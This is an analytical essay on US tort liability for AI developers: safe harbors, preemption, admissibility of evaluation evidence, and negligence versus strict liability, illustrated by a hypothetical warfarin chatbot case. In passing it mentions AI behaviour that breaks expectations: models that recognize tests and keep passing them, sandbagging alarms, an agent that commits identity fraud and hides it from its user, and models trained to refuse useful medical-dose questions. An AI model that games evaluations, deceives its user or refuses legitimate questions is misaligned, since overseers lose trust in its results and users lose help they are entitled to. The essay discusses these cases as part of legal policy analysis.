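If Anthropic's draft became law, every large lab would have an evaluator's report, and both sides in a lawsuit would want to use it. A favorable report should count for little, because the lab would have chosen and paid the evaluator and the draft sets no minimum method for evaluations. A critical report could badly damage the lab's defense, since the lab's own contractor would have warned it of the danger. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

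### Federal preemption

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, could matter more than any of these proposals because state law governs most injury suits. In 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on many state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order alone can't override state tort law.

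Congress has since considered narrower versions. The Great American AI Act would block state laws related to AI development for three years, Roll Call reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that the bill as written would do more harm than good. On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would set national rules on independent audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). None of these bills appears to have become law, so SB 53 remains in force and the RAISE Act is due to take effect on time.

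Hashim writes that both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would displace laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act while leaving child safety laws and some others in place. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Suspending a model is different from awarding damages, so on Hashim's description the man in the warfarin case could still sue. But a developer might argue that a large verdict over inadequate testing amounts to a state testing rule.

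Earlier Supreme Court decisions suggest when that argument would work. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court barred claims over a heart catheter because the FDA had reviewed and approved that specific device, under a statute that expressly displaced state requirements that differed from federal ones. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient who had lost an arm sue over an inadequate drug warning, even though the FDA had approved the label. Congress had not expressly preempted such claims for drugs, and the company could have strengthened the warning on its own.

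A federal law that only required labs to publish reports would resemble *Wyeth*, because labs would be free to test more, as the drug company was free to warn more. If a federal agency approved each model after a prescribed set of tests, and Congress barred any different state requirement, the developer's position would be closer to *Riegel*. The absence of a federal rule would be an even weaker defense than a reporting law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Coast Guard had decided not to require propeller guards on boats, and the Court held that this didn't prevent a suit over a boat engine that lacked one.

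### The argument over safe harbors

The case for a safe harbor is that a developer can spend heavily on tests and still face a jury that thinks it should have run a different one. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* considers protecting developers from liability if they accept a central regulator, or if they follow best practices set by companies or a standards body. Under the second option, a startup with a new approach could ignore the best practices and rely on insurance. The essay acknowledges that regulators are vulnerable to politics and that courts tend to erode legal limits on liability over time.

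Some states have already tied legal defenses to computer security frameworks. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense to certain data breach lawsuits if their security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, including NIST's. When the framework changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a defense to companies that substantially comply with NIST's guidance on generative AI. But only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, so the defense doesn't apply in private injury suits.

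AI evaluation changes faster than computer security, so a legislature could easily choose a method that stops working. Anthropic's newest models, for example, nearly always pass one type of hacking exercise. A statute that had named that type of exercise would now protect developers for running a test that reveals almost nothing. A test that models learn to recognize would be worse, because it could keep producing reassuring results after it stopped working.

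Suppose a flaw is expected to cause $10 million of harm. An approved test costs $1 million and prevents 30% of the harm. A newer test costs $3 million and prevents 70%.

| | No test | Approved test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that still occurs | $10 million | $7 million | $3 million |
| Developer's total cost if it pays for all of that harm | $10 million | $8 million | $6 million |
| Developer's total cost if it pays for a fifth of that harm | $2 million | $2.4 million | $3.6 million |

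If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it chooses the newer test. A safe harbor for the approved test would cut the developer's cost of choosing that test to $1 million, so it would switch, and harm would rise by $4 million. But if most victims never sue or can't prove causation, and the developer pays for only a fifth of the harm, it runs no test. In that case, the developer would run the approved test if it came with the safe harbor, which would prevent $3 million of harm.

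The case for a safe harbor is therefore strongest where lawsuits currently do little to encourage testing. Nobody knows how much of the harm AI developers will have to pay for, because most of the cases are still pending or have settled. A safe harbor would also take away the claims of victims whom the approved test failed to protect. A legislature could reduce their losses by requiring developers to carry insurance or contribute to a compensation fund.

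Lawmakers could also limit the protection to the kind of harm tested, since passing a test for biological weapons should not protect a developer from a suit about drug interactions. Compliance could create a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could overcome by showing that the developer knew its model recognized the test. The protection could also expire unless an agency renewed it. SB 53 already does something similar on a small scale. California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports, but must withdraw that acceptance if the federal rule no longer meets the law's conditions.

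Given the evidence about today's evaluations, lawmakers could defensibly grant a temporary presumption of reasonable care for passing a specific, well-measured test, but not full immunity for passing a general set of safety tests. Nobody knows what share of dangerous flaws the general tests would miss.

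## Which evaluation results can a jury hear, and what can they prove?

If no statute settles how much testing was enough, both sides in the warfarin case will want to show the jury evaluation results. The judge first decides which results the jury may hear. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts often treat technical standards as a question of evidence. Judges often have to decide whether hearing about a standard would help or mislead jurors, but seldom whether the standard is the law.

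### What the survey of tort decisions found

The survey covers 107 reported decisions. The researchers searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability" and kept the cases that discussed standards substantively. They summarized each case and gave the summaries to ChatGPT, which looked for patterns and drafted the parts of the article on the cases and on AI. Hurwitz then revised the draft, but some errors remain. For example, one footnote combines the names of a Pennsylvania case and a New York case and attributes the result to a Michigan court. A lawyer should read any opinion the article cites before relying on it.

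The main finding is that complying with a standard almost never decides a case as a matter of law. The survey can't show how often defendants won because their certificates persuaded jurors, since reported decisions leave out most verdicts and nearly all settlements.

Hurwitz and Lu turn the cases into a checklist for any standard that a party offers in court:

- Is the claim for negligence or for a defective product, and if so what kind of defect?
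- What is the standard supposed to prove?
- Who wrote it, and how?
- Does it apply to this defendant and this risk?
- Did it exist at the time?
- Is the real dispute about whether the expert is reliable?
- Does a statute give it more force than ordinary evidence?

Suppose the warfarin developer proves that it followed NIST's draft advice on benchmarks. The advice comes from a respected agency and applies to developers. But it explains how to run and report a benchmark, not whether to test long conversations, so following it proves little about how the developer handled the risk that put the man in hospital. The evidence is even weaker if he took the ibuprofen before January 2026, when NIST published the draft.

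The article also sorts AI standards into four families. Management standards, such as NIST's risk framework and ISO/IEC 42001, describe how a company should organize its safety work. Testing standards cover benchmarks and red-teaming. Operational standards cover precautions after release, such as monitoring and age checks. Labeling and marketing standards limit what a company may claim about its product. Testing standards bear most directly on whether a developer should have found a flaw, but they are the least settled. Much of the existing material is in system cards and red-team reports that developers write about their own products, and Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to trust these less than they trust mature engineering standards.

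### The judge as gatekeeper

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a qualified expert can explain evaluation results to a jury in federal court if the testimony will help the jury, rests on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. The side calling the expert must show that each requirement is more likely than not met.

The leading decision is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children with birth defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a drug their mothers had taken for morning sickness. Their experts relied on animal studies and a new analysis of existing human studies. The lower courts excluded this evidence because scientists didn't generally accept the methods. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was only one consideration. A judge should also ask whether the method can be tested and has been,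 whether it has been peer reviewed, and what its error rate is.

The families lost anyway. When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit in 1995, the court excluded their experts again, partly because the experts had done their work for the lawsuit and hadn't published it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's gatekeeping duty to engineers and other technical experts, but said the factors are flexible.

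### A red-team report and a benchmark

In the warfarin case, the developer might offer a red-team report from before the release. Its testers attacked the model for three weeks, found and fixed twelve flaws, and concluded that the model was safe for health questions. The injured man's expert might offer a benchmark designed after the injury, in which 500 simulated users mention a blood thinner and ask about pain forty messages later. The model fails to warn 55 of them, or 11%.

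| Factor | Developer's red-team report | Injured man's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test it? | Yes for the recorded attacks; no for the claim that the model was safe | Yes, if the expert shares the script and used the version that gave the advice |
| Error rate | Nobody knows what share of flaws the testers missed | Chance alone puts the true rate between about 8% and 14%; errors in grading need a separate check |
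| Peer review | Usually none for the report, though researchers have published on the methods | None for the script, but some support if it adapts a published test |
| General acceptance | Wide for finding flaws; little for proving that none remain | Growing for simulated conversations; none for this script |

A judge should admit the red-team report as evidence of what the testers tried and found, but its conclusion that the model was safe is much weaker evidence.

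The benchmark has better numbers, but the expert who wrote it knew which result would help the client. If the expert tried thirty scripts and reported the one with the most failures, the 11% would mean very little. The expert could reduce this suspicion by adapting a published test, fixing the script and grading rules before running it, and handing over every result. Even then, the benchmark would show only how often the model fails, not that the developer should have run such a test before the release.

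The rule against hearsay generally bars out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. The rule doesn't cover an opposing party's statements, so a plaintiff can generally use a developer's own report against the developer. A developer that offers the report in its own favor needs an exception, such as the one for routine business records, or an expert who reasonably relied on it. The flaws listed in a report are therefore easier to get before the jury than its reassuring conclusions.

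Under Rule 403, a judge may exclude even reliable evidence if the danger of unfairly prejudicing, confusing or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A judge could plausibly exclude Anthropic's evidence that a model recognized its own actions as transgressive, or a list of sandbagging alarms that are mostly false.

### California's different rule

Many AI injury suits will never reach a federal judge. Ramakrishnan's list of early cases includes *Raine* and *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, both filed in California state courts, which don't follow *Daubert*.

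California's main decision on when to exclude expert testimony is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). Sargon, a small maker of dental implants, sought lost profits from the university, which it said had mishandled a clinical trial. Its annual profits had peaked at about $101,000. Its expert estimated the lost profits at between $200 million and more than $1 billion, on the theory that the company would have joined the industry's leaders. The California Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the testimony. It told judges to keep out opinions that rest on material experts can't reasonably use, that don't follow from that material, or that are speculative. It also warned them not to choose between competing experts.

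For most AI evidence, *Sargon* and *Daubert* should lead to similar results. An expert who estimates the number of injuries among real users from an 11% failure rate in simulations alone would have trouble getting that opinion admitted under either.

The larger difference is that California still requires the relevant scientific community to generally accept a new scientific technique, under *People v. Kelly* (1976), a case about identifying a caller from a voiceprint. Courts apply this requirement mainly to techniques that might seem infallible to jurors. It probably doesn't apply to a benchmark, because jurors can read the conversations and judge the answers themselves, but it may apply to an interpretability probe. A federal judge could admit results from a probe with a measured error rate even if researchers still disagreed about the method, while a California judge might have to exclude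 them until researchers agreed.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal judge ruled on similar disputes about an automated system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles per hour, and was reaching for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through a T-intersection and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

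Both sides relied on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) standard, which sorts automated driving into levels. Autopilot was Level 2, at which the driver stays responsible. Tesla argued that under the SAE's guidance the driver alone decides when to use the system, so Tesla had no duty to block it on unsuitable roads. The plaintiffs pointed out that, under the same guidance, only Level 5 systems have no limits on where they can operate. Tesla's manual told drivers to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, and Card Sound Road was neither.

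Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida left the dispute to the jury in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). She cited a Florida decision that complying with industry standards is "merely evidence" that a product isn't defective. She also noted evidence that other carmakers had restricted their systems to suitable roads, and that federal accident investigators had recommended this before the crash. AI developers should expect similar arguments over any standard that divides responsibility between the company that trains a model and the people who use it.

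Bloom was fairly generous to the experts. Alan Moore, an accident reconstruction engineer, thought McGee would have paid more attention if misusing Autopilot had led to a week's suspension. He relied partly on undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Bloom doubted that these amounted to an "empirical study", but admitted the opinion because Moore also had the car's logs and relevant experience. The logs showed that Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months.

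The judge excluded Moore's opinion that it was risky to sell a car with "beta" software, because he never explained what Tesla meant by the word or how much risk it added. An AI expert who testifies only that a developer released a model "too early" would have the same problem. The expert needs to name the missing test and explain what it would probably have found.

Tesla's expert had tested a Mercedes, a Subaru and a Volvo to show that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash. In one set of tests, the cars approached the back of a target at 25 miles per hour in daylight. In two others, they approached the side of an SUV at about 60 miles per hour at night. Tesla said the first two sets only showed what technology existed and didn't need to resemble the crash, but Bloom required all three sets to be substantially similar to it. She excluded the daylight tests and admitted the rest.

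By the same reasoning, the warfarin developer could have trouble getting its 97% score on isolated questions admitted as proof that the model handled drug interactions safely. The injured man's expert would also need to run tests that match the real conversation, including its length, the model version and any hidden instructions from the developer.

The jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla's share of the damages was about $243 million, most of it punitive, and that the plaintiffs said they had offered to accept $60 million. Tesla argued afterward that the verdict lacked reliable expert evidence, but Bloom upheld it in February 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reported that the company was expected to appeal. Until an appeals court rules, *Benavides* is useful as an example but does not bind other courts.

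### Tests and repairs that came later

An evaluation done after an injury can prove only some things about the past. Hurwitz and Lu contrast two decisions about standards published after the fact. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), Mississippi's highest court held that an engineering standard published in 1975 couldn't by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let experts use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible.

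The expert's benchmark in the warfarin case could likewise show that the model had the flaw on the day it gave the advice. If the benchmark's components existed at the time, it could also show that the developer could have run such a test. It couldn't show that the developer knew about the flaw.

Under Rule 407, a plaintiff can't prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning by showing that the defendant later took a measure that would have made the injury less likely. Otherwise, a company might hesitate to fix a danger for fear that the fix would look like an admission of fault. Daily Journal makes this point about a Tesla recall in another Autopilot case. A plaintiff may still use the measure for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

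If the warfarin developer added a drug-interaction check a month after the injury, it can keep the jury from hearing about the check by conceding that it could have added one earlier. But it can then no longer argue that no safer design existed.

The rule limiting evidence of remedial measures taken after an injury generally doesn't cover tests. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopter Textron* (1986), a federal appeals court held that a stress test carried out after a crash was not a remedial measure, because a test doesn't itself make anything safer. In an AI case, the jury might therefore hear that the developer tested the system after the injury and found the flaw, but not that the developer fixed it.

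California protects defendants less. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), its Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability, so the plaintiff could show that the company switched to a stronger metal for a gearbox after his accident. Jurors in a San Francisco court could therefore hear about a chatbot's new safeguards when deciding a strict liability claim, with an instruction not to use them to decide negligence.

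Judges developed these rules for products that change every few years, but a chatbot may change every few weeks. Suppose a model injures one user in March, the developer updates it in April, and the updated model injures another user in May. Rule 407 restricts how the first user's lawyer can use the April update as evidence, but it doesn't restrict the second user's lawyer, because the update came before the second injury. If a court tries the two claims together, jurors will have to consider the update for one claim and ignore it for the other.

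It can also be hard to tell whether an update is a repair. A new model may recall medicines better only because it is better overall. The text of Rule 407 doesn't require a safety motive, so a developer could argue that every improved model is a remedial measure. If judges accepted that, much of the evidence about a model's later versions would be hard to use against the developer.

Updates can also destroy the evidence. Even if the developer keeps the old model's weights, an expert who wants to rerun a test also needs the hidden instructions, the settings and any memory of earlier chats. Once a developer reasonably expects a lawsuit, it has to preserve relevant evidence. Under the federal rules, if it deletes electronic records to deprive the other side of them, the judge may tell jurors to presume the records were unfavorable.

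### A lab's own rules as evidence

A safety framework can help a developer by showing that the company thought about risk in an organized way. But the plaintiff's lawyer can also compare the promises in the framework with what the company did.

In *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), Massachusetts's highest court upheld a company's conviction for vehicular homicide after its dump truck backed over and killed a police officer. The truck had no working back-up alarm. The law didn't require one, but the company's own safety manual did, and the court held that jurors could treat the breach of the manual as evidence of negligence. Vehicular homicide in Massachusetts requires only ordinary negligence.

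Indiana's highest court was more cautious in *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002). A customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors they could consider the store's manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart regarded as ordinary care. The high court ordered a new trial, reasoning that a company's rules may exceed ordinary care and that the legal standard doesn't depend on what the company believes.

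The decisions are compatible. Jurors may hear that a lab broke its own rule, but the rule doesn't set the standard of care. A broken rule is strongest as evidence when it names a specific precaution against the danger that hurt the plaintiff, as the truck company's rule did. The developer's internal launch checklist would therefore help the man in the warfarin case more than a framework about catastrophes would, if the checklist required a test of medical conversations and nobody ran it.

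### When a promise becomes a duty

A plaintiff may go further and argue that a promise created a duty that didn't exist before. Lawyers call this a voluntary undertaking. The classic example is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a barge ran aground near a lighthouse whose light had allegedly failed. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse there, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working.

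Under the usual rule, someone who undertakes to protect others is liable for physical harm if they do it carelessly and either increase the risk or cause people to rely on that protection. Hurwitz and Lu discuss a 2017 ruling in litigation over Syngenta's genetically modified corn. The plaintiffs, who had lost only money, said the company had undertaken to follow an industry policy. The judge refused to find a duty on that basis.

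The warfarin case involves physical injury, but the man would still struggle to use this doctrine. He probably never read the developer's framework, so he didn't rely on it. Breaking the promise also left him no worse off than if the developer had never made it. The doctrine is easier to use if a hospital stopped checking the chatbot's advice because the developer had promised to test every update for drug interactions. A patient injured by a bad update could then argue that the promise had removed a safeguard.

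Specific promises are also riskier than general ones outside this doctrine. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered an anonymous messaging app that had promised to unmask and ban users who bullied others. The family of a teenager who killed himself said it had done neither. The court let their misrepresentation claims proceed but held that their product liability claims were barred by the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts. A general statement about caring for safety would have been much weaker support for the misrepresentation claims.

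### States where compliance is irrelevant

In some strict liability cases, the jury can't hear that a product met safety standards. Pennsylvania is the clearest example. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2023), a carpenter fell through the platform of a mobile scaffold, and the state's highest court upheld the exclusion of the manufacturer's evidence that the scaffold met federal and industry standards. The court reasoned that compliance is evidence of the manufacturer's conduct and the standards body's opinion, not of the product's characteristics.

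The Montana Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Malcolm v. Evenflo* (2009), a case about a baby who died in a car seat. It upheld the trial court's ruling that jurors deciding whether the seat was defective could not hear evidence that it met a federal standard. But it threw out the punitive damages because jurors should have heard that evidence when deciding whether to punish Evenflo.

California takes a middle position. *Kim v. Toyota* (2018) was about a pickup truck without electronic stability control, which no competitor included as standard equipment on its pickups. The California Supreme Court held that jurors could consider the industry's practice when weighing the costs and benefits of the design, but not as proof that Toyota had behaved reasonably.

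If other judges follow *Sullivan*, an AI developer sued only in strict liability in Pennsylvania couldn't tell the jury that it followed NIST's guidance. It should still be able to offer test results, because a failure rate is a fact about the product. Plaintiffs who want to keep evidence of the developer's compliance from the jury would have a reason to drop their negligence claims.

### Who could testify

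All of this assumes that both sides can find a credible expert. Such experts are scarce, though nobody seems to have measured the shortage, because most people who have tested the most capable models with deep access work for the labs or for outside groups that need the labs' permission. A researcher who testifies against a lab may fear losing that access, and one who testifies for it will have to answer questions about the relationship. Courts usually let the jury weigh this kind of bias rather than exclude the witness.

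Government testers are unlikely to testify. CAISI's staff are Commerce Department employees, who generally need permission to testify in private lawsuits, and AISI's staff work in Britain. University researchers are more independent but often have no more access than the public.

A judge could give a plaintiff's expert temporary access to a model's internals under strict confidentiality, much as experts in patent cases inspect secret source code on a computer with no internet connection. The plaintiff would still have to pay for the expert's time and the computing, which few individuals could afford unless their lawyers advanced the money.

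Judges can also appoint their own experts, under Rule 706 in federal court and a similar statute in California. In 1996 Judge Sam Pointer, who was coordinating thousands of federal suits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists to review the research. In 1998 they reported that the research didn't show that implants caused immune system diseases. The judge overseeing the coordinated ChatGPT cases could use such a panel to assess tests of long conversations. It would need to work faster than Pointer's, because OpenAI may replace the model several times in two years.

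## Do immature evaluation methods protect developers or expose them?

Suppose the experts in the warfarin case agree that when the developer released its model, nobody knew how well any test of long conversations worked. The developer will argue that skipping a test of unknown value can't have been careless. The injured man will argue that it was careless to let a chatbot answer medical questions when nobody knew how to test it. Legal scholars disagree about which argument should win. The plaintiffs in two lawsuits from November 2026 treat the lack of reliable methods as the wrong itself.

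Whether immature evaluation methods protect or expose developers depends largely on who has the burden of proof. A test with an unknown error rate is weak evidence for both sides, so it hurts the side that has to prove its case. In an ordinary negligence case, that is the injured person.

### The case that weak methods protect developers

Bryan Choi first addressed a similar problem in ordinary software. In *Crashworthy Code* (2019), he argued that software is too complex for courts to judge its makers by whether they prevented every error. He wanted courts to ask whether the maker had limited the harm from inevitable errors, much as they ask whether a car protects its occupants in a crash.

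In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) doubts that a standard of reasonable care will work well for AI, because it depends on shared norms and works badly when people in a field disagree deeply. Decades of effort have not produced an agreed definition of reasonable software development, and there is little evidence that any one approach is safer than another. Ignorance of a common technique wouldn't excuse a developer, but the developer "would not be expected to incorporate cutting-edge research" that isn't well established in practice. On that view, a developer would probably have no duty to use a test from a recent paper on long conversations.

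Choi sees some hope that commercial developers will agree on standards, because they form a small community and use similar methods. Until then, he suggests, the customary standard that courts apply to doctors may fit AI better. A professional can meet that standard by following a recognized minority school of thought, so a lab that relied on red-teaming could defend itself against experts who preferred benchmarks. Developers would still have to testify about their usual practices, and the standard would not excuse obviously unacceptable ones. In *AI Malpractice*, published the same year, Choi preferred strict liability for the time being.

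Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks courts examine too little of a defendant's conduct in negligence cases. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, Weil (2025) writes in *The Case for AI Liability*, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. In AI cases, he expects courts to ask only whether the company used "well-established alignment techniques and safety practices", and not whether it was reasonable to build the system given how little anyone knows about controlling it. If he is right, developers have few duties to breach while the field has few established techniques. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil writes that "negligence doctrine has no purchase" on failures that current science can't predict or prevent.

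Weil is also concerned about causation. He imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals strangers' identities with fraudulent emails and hides this from the user. The victims would have to prove that the developer omitted a specific precaution that would have prevented the thefts, "which may not be possible". Even if they proved that the developer should have tested more, they would still have to show that more testing would have prevented the thefts, which is hard when a test misses many flaws.

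### The case that they expose developers

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do, and negligence law mostly concerns care. If a truck driver takes a longer road because it is prettier, the extra miles put more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent. Ramakrishnan argues that this distinction doesn't help an AI developer, because releasing a model "notwithstanding a substantial residual risk" can naturally be called a lack of care, and courts sometimes find a breach in the decision to do something at all. Releasing a dangerous system on the ground that nobody could predict what it would do also violates social norms, unlike taking a scenic route.

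The precedents support this principle but set a high bar. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's highest court said that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows or should know is "too harmful to be used by anyone". A general-purpose chatbot that helps millions of people will rarely meet that description. Ramakrishnan also cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman on the road outside the ground. One judge said that people shouldn't play cricket where they can't do so without substantial risk to others, but the club won because balls had rarely reached the road.

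A plaintiff would struggle to persuade a judge that nobody should have released a chatbot, but could more easily argue that the developer should have limited the first release to a few thousand users, monitored medical conversations, or kept an agent away from bank accounts until the developer understood the risk. A developer can take these ordinary precautions even without a good test. Weil's category of injuries that no known precaution would have prevented is therefore probably smaller than it first appears.

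Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead said that they were careful. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI describes "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health" and says that GPT-4o passed. Once a company has told a jury that its tests were thorough, it will find it awkward to argue that nobody knew how to test.

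### When the malfunction is the evidence

Under the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes, some plaintiffs could reach a jury without an expert on testing. Courts could define a malfunction as behavior that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, or as behavior that violates clear expectations of safety. Encouraging a user's suicide would qualify under either definition. The warfarin case probably qualifies only under the second, because giving careless advice isn't a crime, but people clearly expect a chatbot not to recommend a drug that conflicts with one they have just mentioned. A plausible diagnosis that turned out to be wrong would not be a malfunction.

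The idea extends an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a soda bottle broke in a waitress's hand. She couldn't say what the bottler had done wrong, but California's highest court let the jury infer carelessness.

*Escola* also shows why the rule is hard to apply to AI. The court relied partly on evidence that the industry had an almost infallible way to test bottles for hidden defects. When tests are that good, a defective product suggests somebody was careless. Ramakrishnan argues that a bad malfunction similarly suggests that the developer either omitted a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. But when tests are poor, the developer may have tested as well as anyone could and still missed the flaw.

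Ramakrishnan's argument about release is the best answer. A developer that knows its tests miss many flaws also knows that a good result leaves much of the risk. The jury can then decide whether it was reasonable to release the model with that much uncertainty. This justifies letting the jury hear the case, but not assuming that the developer was careless. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version of the doctrine, under which the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. That would be harsh while experts disagree about what reasonable testing is.

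### Relaxed causation

Ramakrishnan answers Weil's point about causation by showing that courts often relax the usual rule when it would defeat a whole group of plausible claims. For example, they may presume that a person would have followed a proper warning. In the warfarin case, this presumption removes one of the four steps the man had to prove and raises the overall probability from about 41% to about 51%, just enough for him to win.

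The most useful precedent for cases where nobody ran the relevant test is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998). A naval hospital in Connecticut mistakenly prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz twice the maximum recommended dose of the drug Danocrine. She developed a rare lung disease and died. Nobody had formally studied such high doses, so her husband had no study showing that she would have survived a normal dose, but experts testified that the drug had probably caused her illness.

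The Second Circuit upheld a judgment in the husband's favor. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a court may find that the negligence caused the accident. The defendant can still produce evidence that it didn't.

Calabresi's rule reverses the effect of an immature method. If the warfarin developer was careless to skip a test of unknown sensitivity, the injured man loses under the ordinary rule because he can't show that the test would probably have found the flaw. Under Calabresi's rule, he can reach the jury, and the developer has no error rate to cite in response. If researchers had shown that the test caught only 20% of such flaws, the developer would have a strong reply.

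California courts have ruled both ways. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened. The state's highest court made the motel prove its failure hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A developer that doesn't test its model or keep logs similarly deprives an injured person of evidence.

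But in *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (2001), the same court ruled against a delivery worker whom unknown men had attacked at an apartment complex. She said the owners should have provided more security, but couldn't show that it would probably have stopped the attackers. Like security guards, AI tests prevent some incidents and miss others, so developers will cite *Saelzler* often. Plaintiffs can reply that the developer controls the model and could have run the test, whereas nobody could rerun the attack in *Saelzler*. Relaxed causation is well established, but it is hard to predict when a court will apply it.

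### Where the scholars really disagree

Suppose a developer runs every published test and adds every known safeguard. Its AI agent then opens the wrong valve at a customer's factory, for reasons nobody can explain, and floods the shop next door. Weil thinks the developer should pay for the damage. Under Ramakrishnan's approach, the shop owner could take the case to a jury, but the developer could still win by persuading jurors that it had been careful and that the agent's benefits justified the remaining risk.

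Neither would excuse the developer just because the agent surprised it, and Choi wouldn't either. He writes that even if a model's behavior were truly unpredictable, the developer would probably remain responsible for "sending out a volatile system without proper controls". The scholars disagree about how courts are likely to apply existing law and about who should bear the loss when a developer really was careful.

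Ramakrishnan seems more likely to be right about how courts will treat shocking failures, and Weil about how they will treat ordinary ones. The judge in *Garcia* let the case proceed even though the complaint didn't identify an agreed industry test that the company had failed to run. But if a chatbot occasionally forgets a medicine, a judge may ask Weil's narrower question about which established practice the developer ignored.

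Who should bear the loss is a policy question. Ramakrishnan worries that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. If a company had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses of a common medicine, it might train its model to refuse such questions, even from people who needed the answer. Weil would encourage useful AI separately, with grants or tax credits. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't remove the incentive to refuse that particular question. This reply is persuasive for information that is useful to most people and dangerous in the hands of a few, but much less so for the flooded shop, since the owner wasn't using the agent and got no benefit from it.

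Even with better tests and easier proof, negligence law generally wouldn't cover purely financial loss, which is the only loss the victims suffer in Weil's example of stolen identities. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognize a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be fraud if a person did it. The closest precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court let fraud victims sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who cheated them.

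### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Weil's main remedy is strict liability. He helped design the Rhode Island bill that would hold developers liable for some of their models' conduct, however careful the developers had been. He also argues that courts could reach a similar result by treating frontier AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares it to blasting with dynamite, where the person who sets off the charge pays for damage from flying rubble even after taking every precaution.

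Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Immature evaluation methods help the plaintiff show such a risk, because more danger remains after a developer has taken reasonable care. Henson (2024) likewise argues in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that strict liability suits AI because its creators acknowledge that they don't know what it can do.

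A developer that defends a negligence claim by arguing that no reasonable test would have found the flaw in its model could find it harder to argue against strict liability for the same injury. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railroad car near Chicago. The Seventh Circuit refused to impose strict liability because careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. An AI developer would want to argue in the same way that reasonable care makes its models safe. It can plead both arguments, but a jury may not believe them both.

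Weil considers training and deploying frontier models "clearly not activities of common usage" because they need so much computing power. But the *Restatement* treats transmitting electricity as common even though only a few companies do it, because most people are connected to the wires. A court could reason the same way about AI, which few companies train but very many people use.

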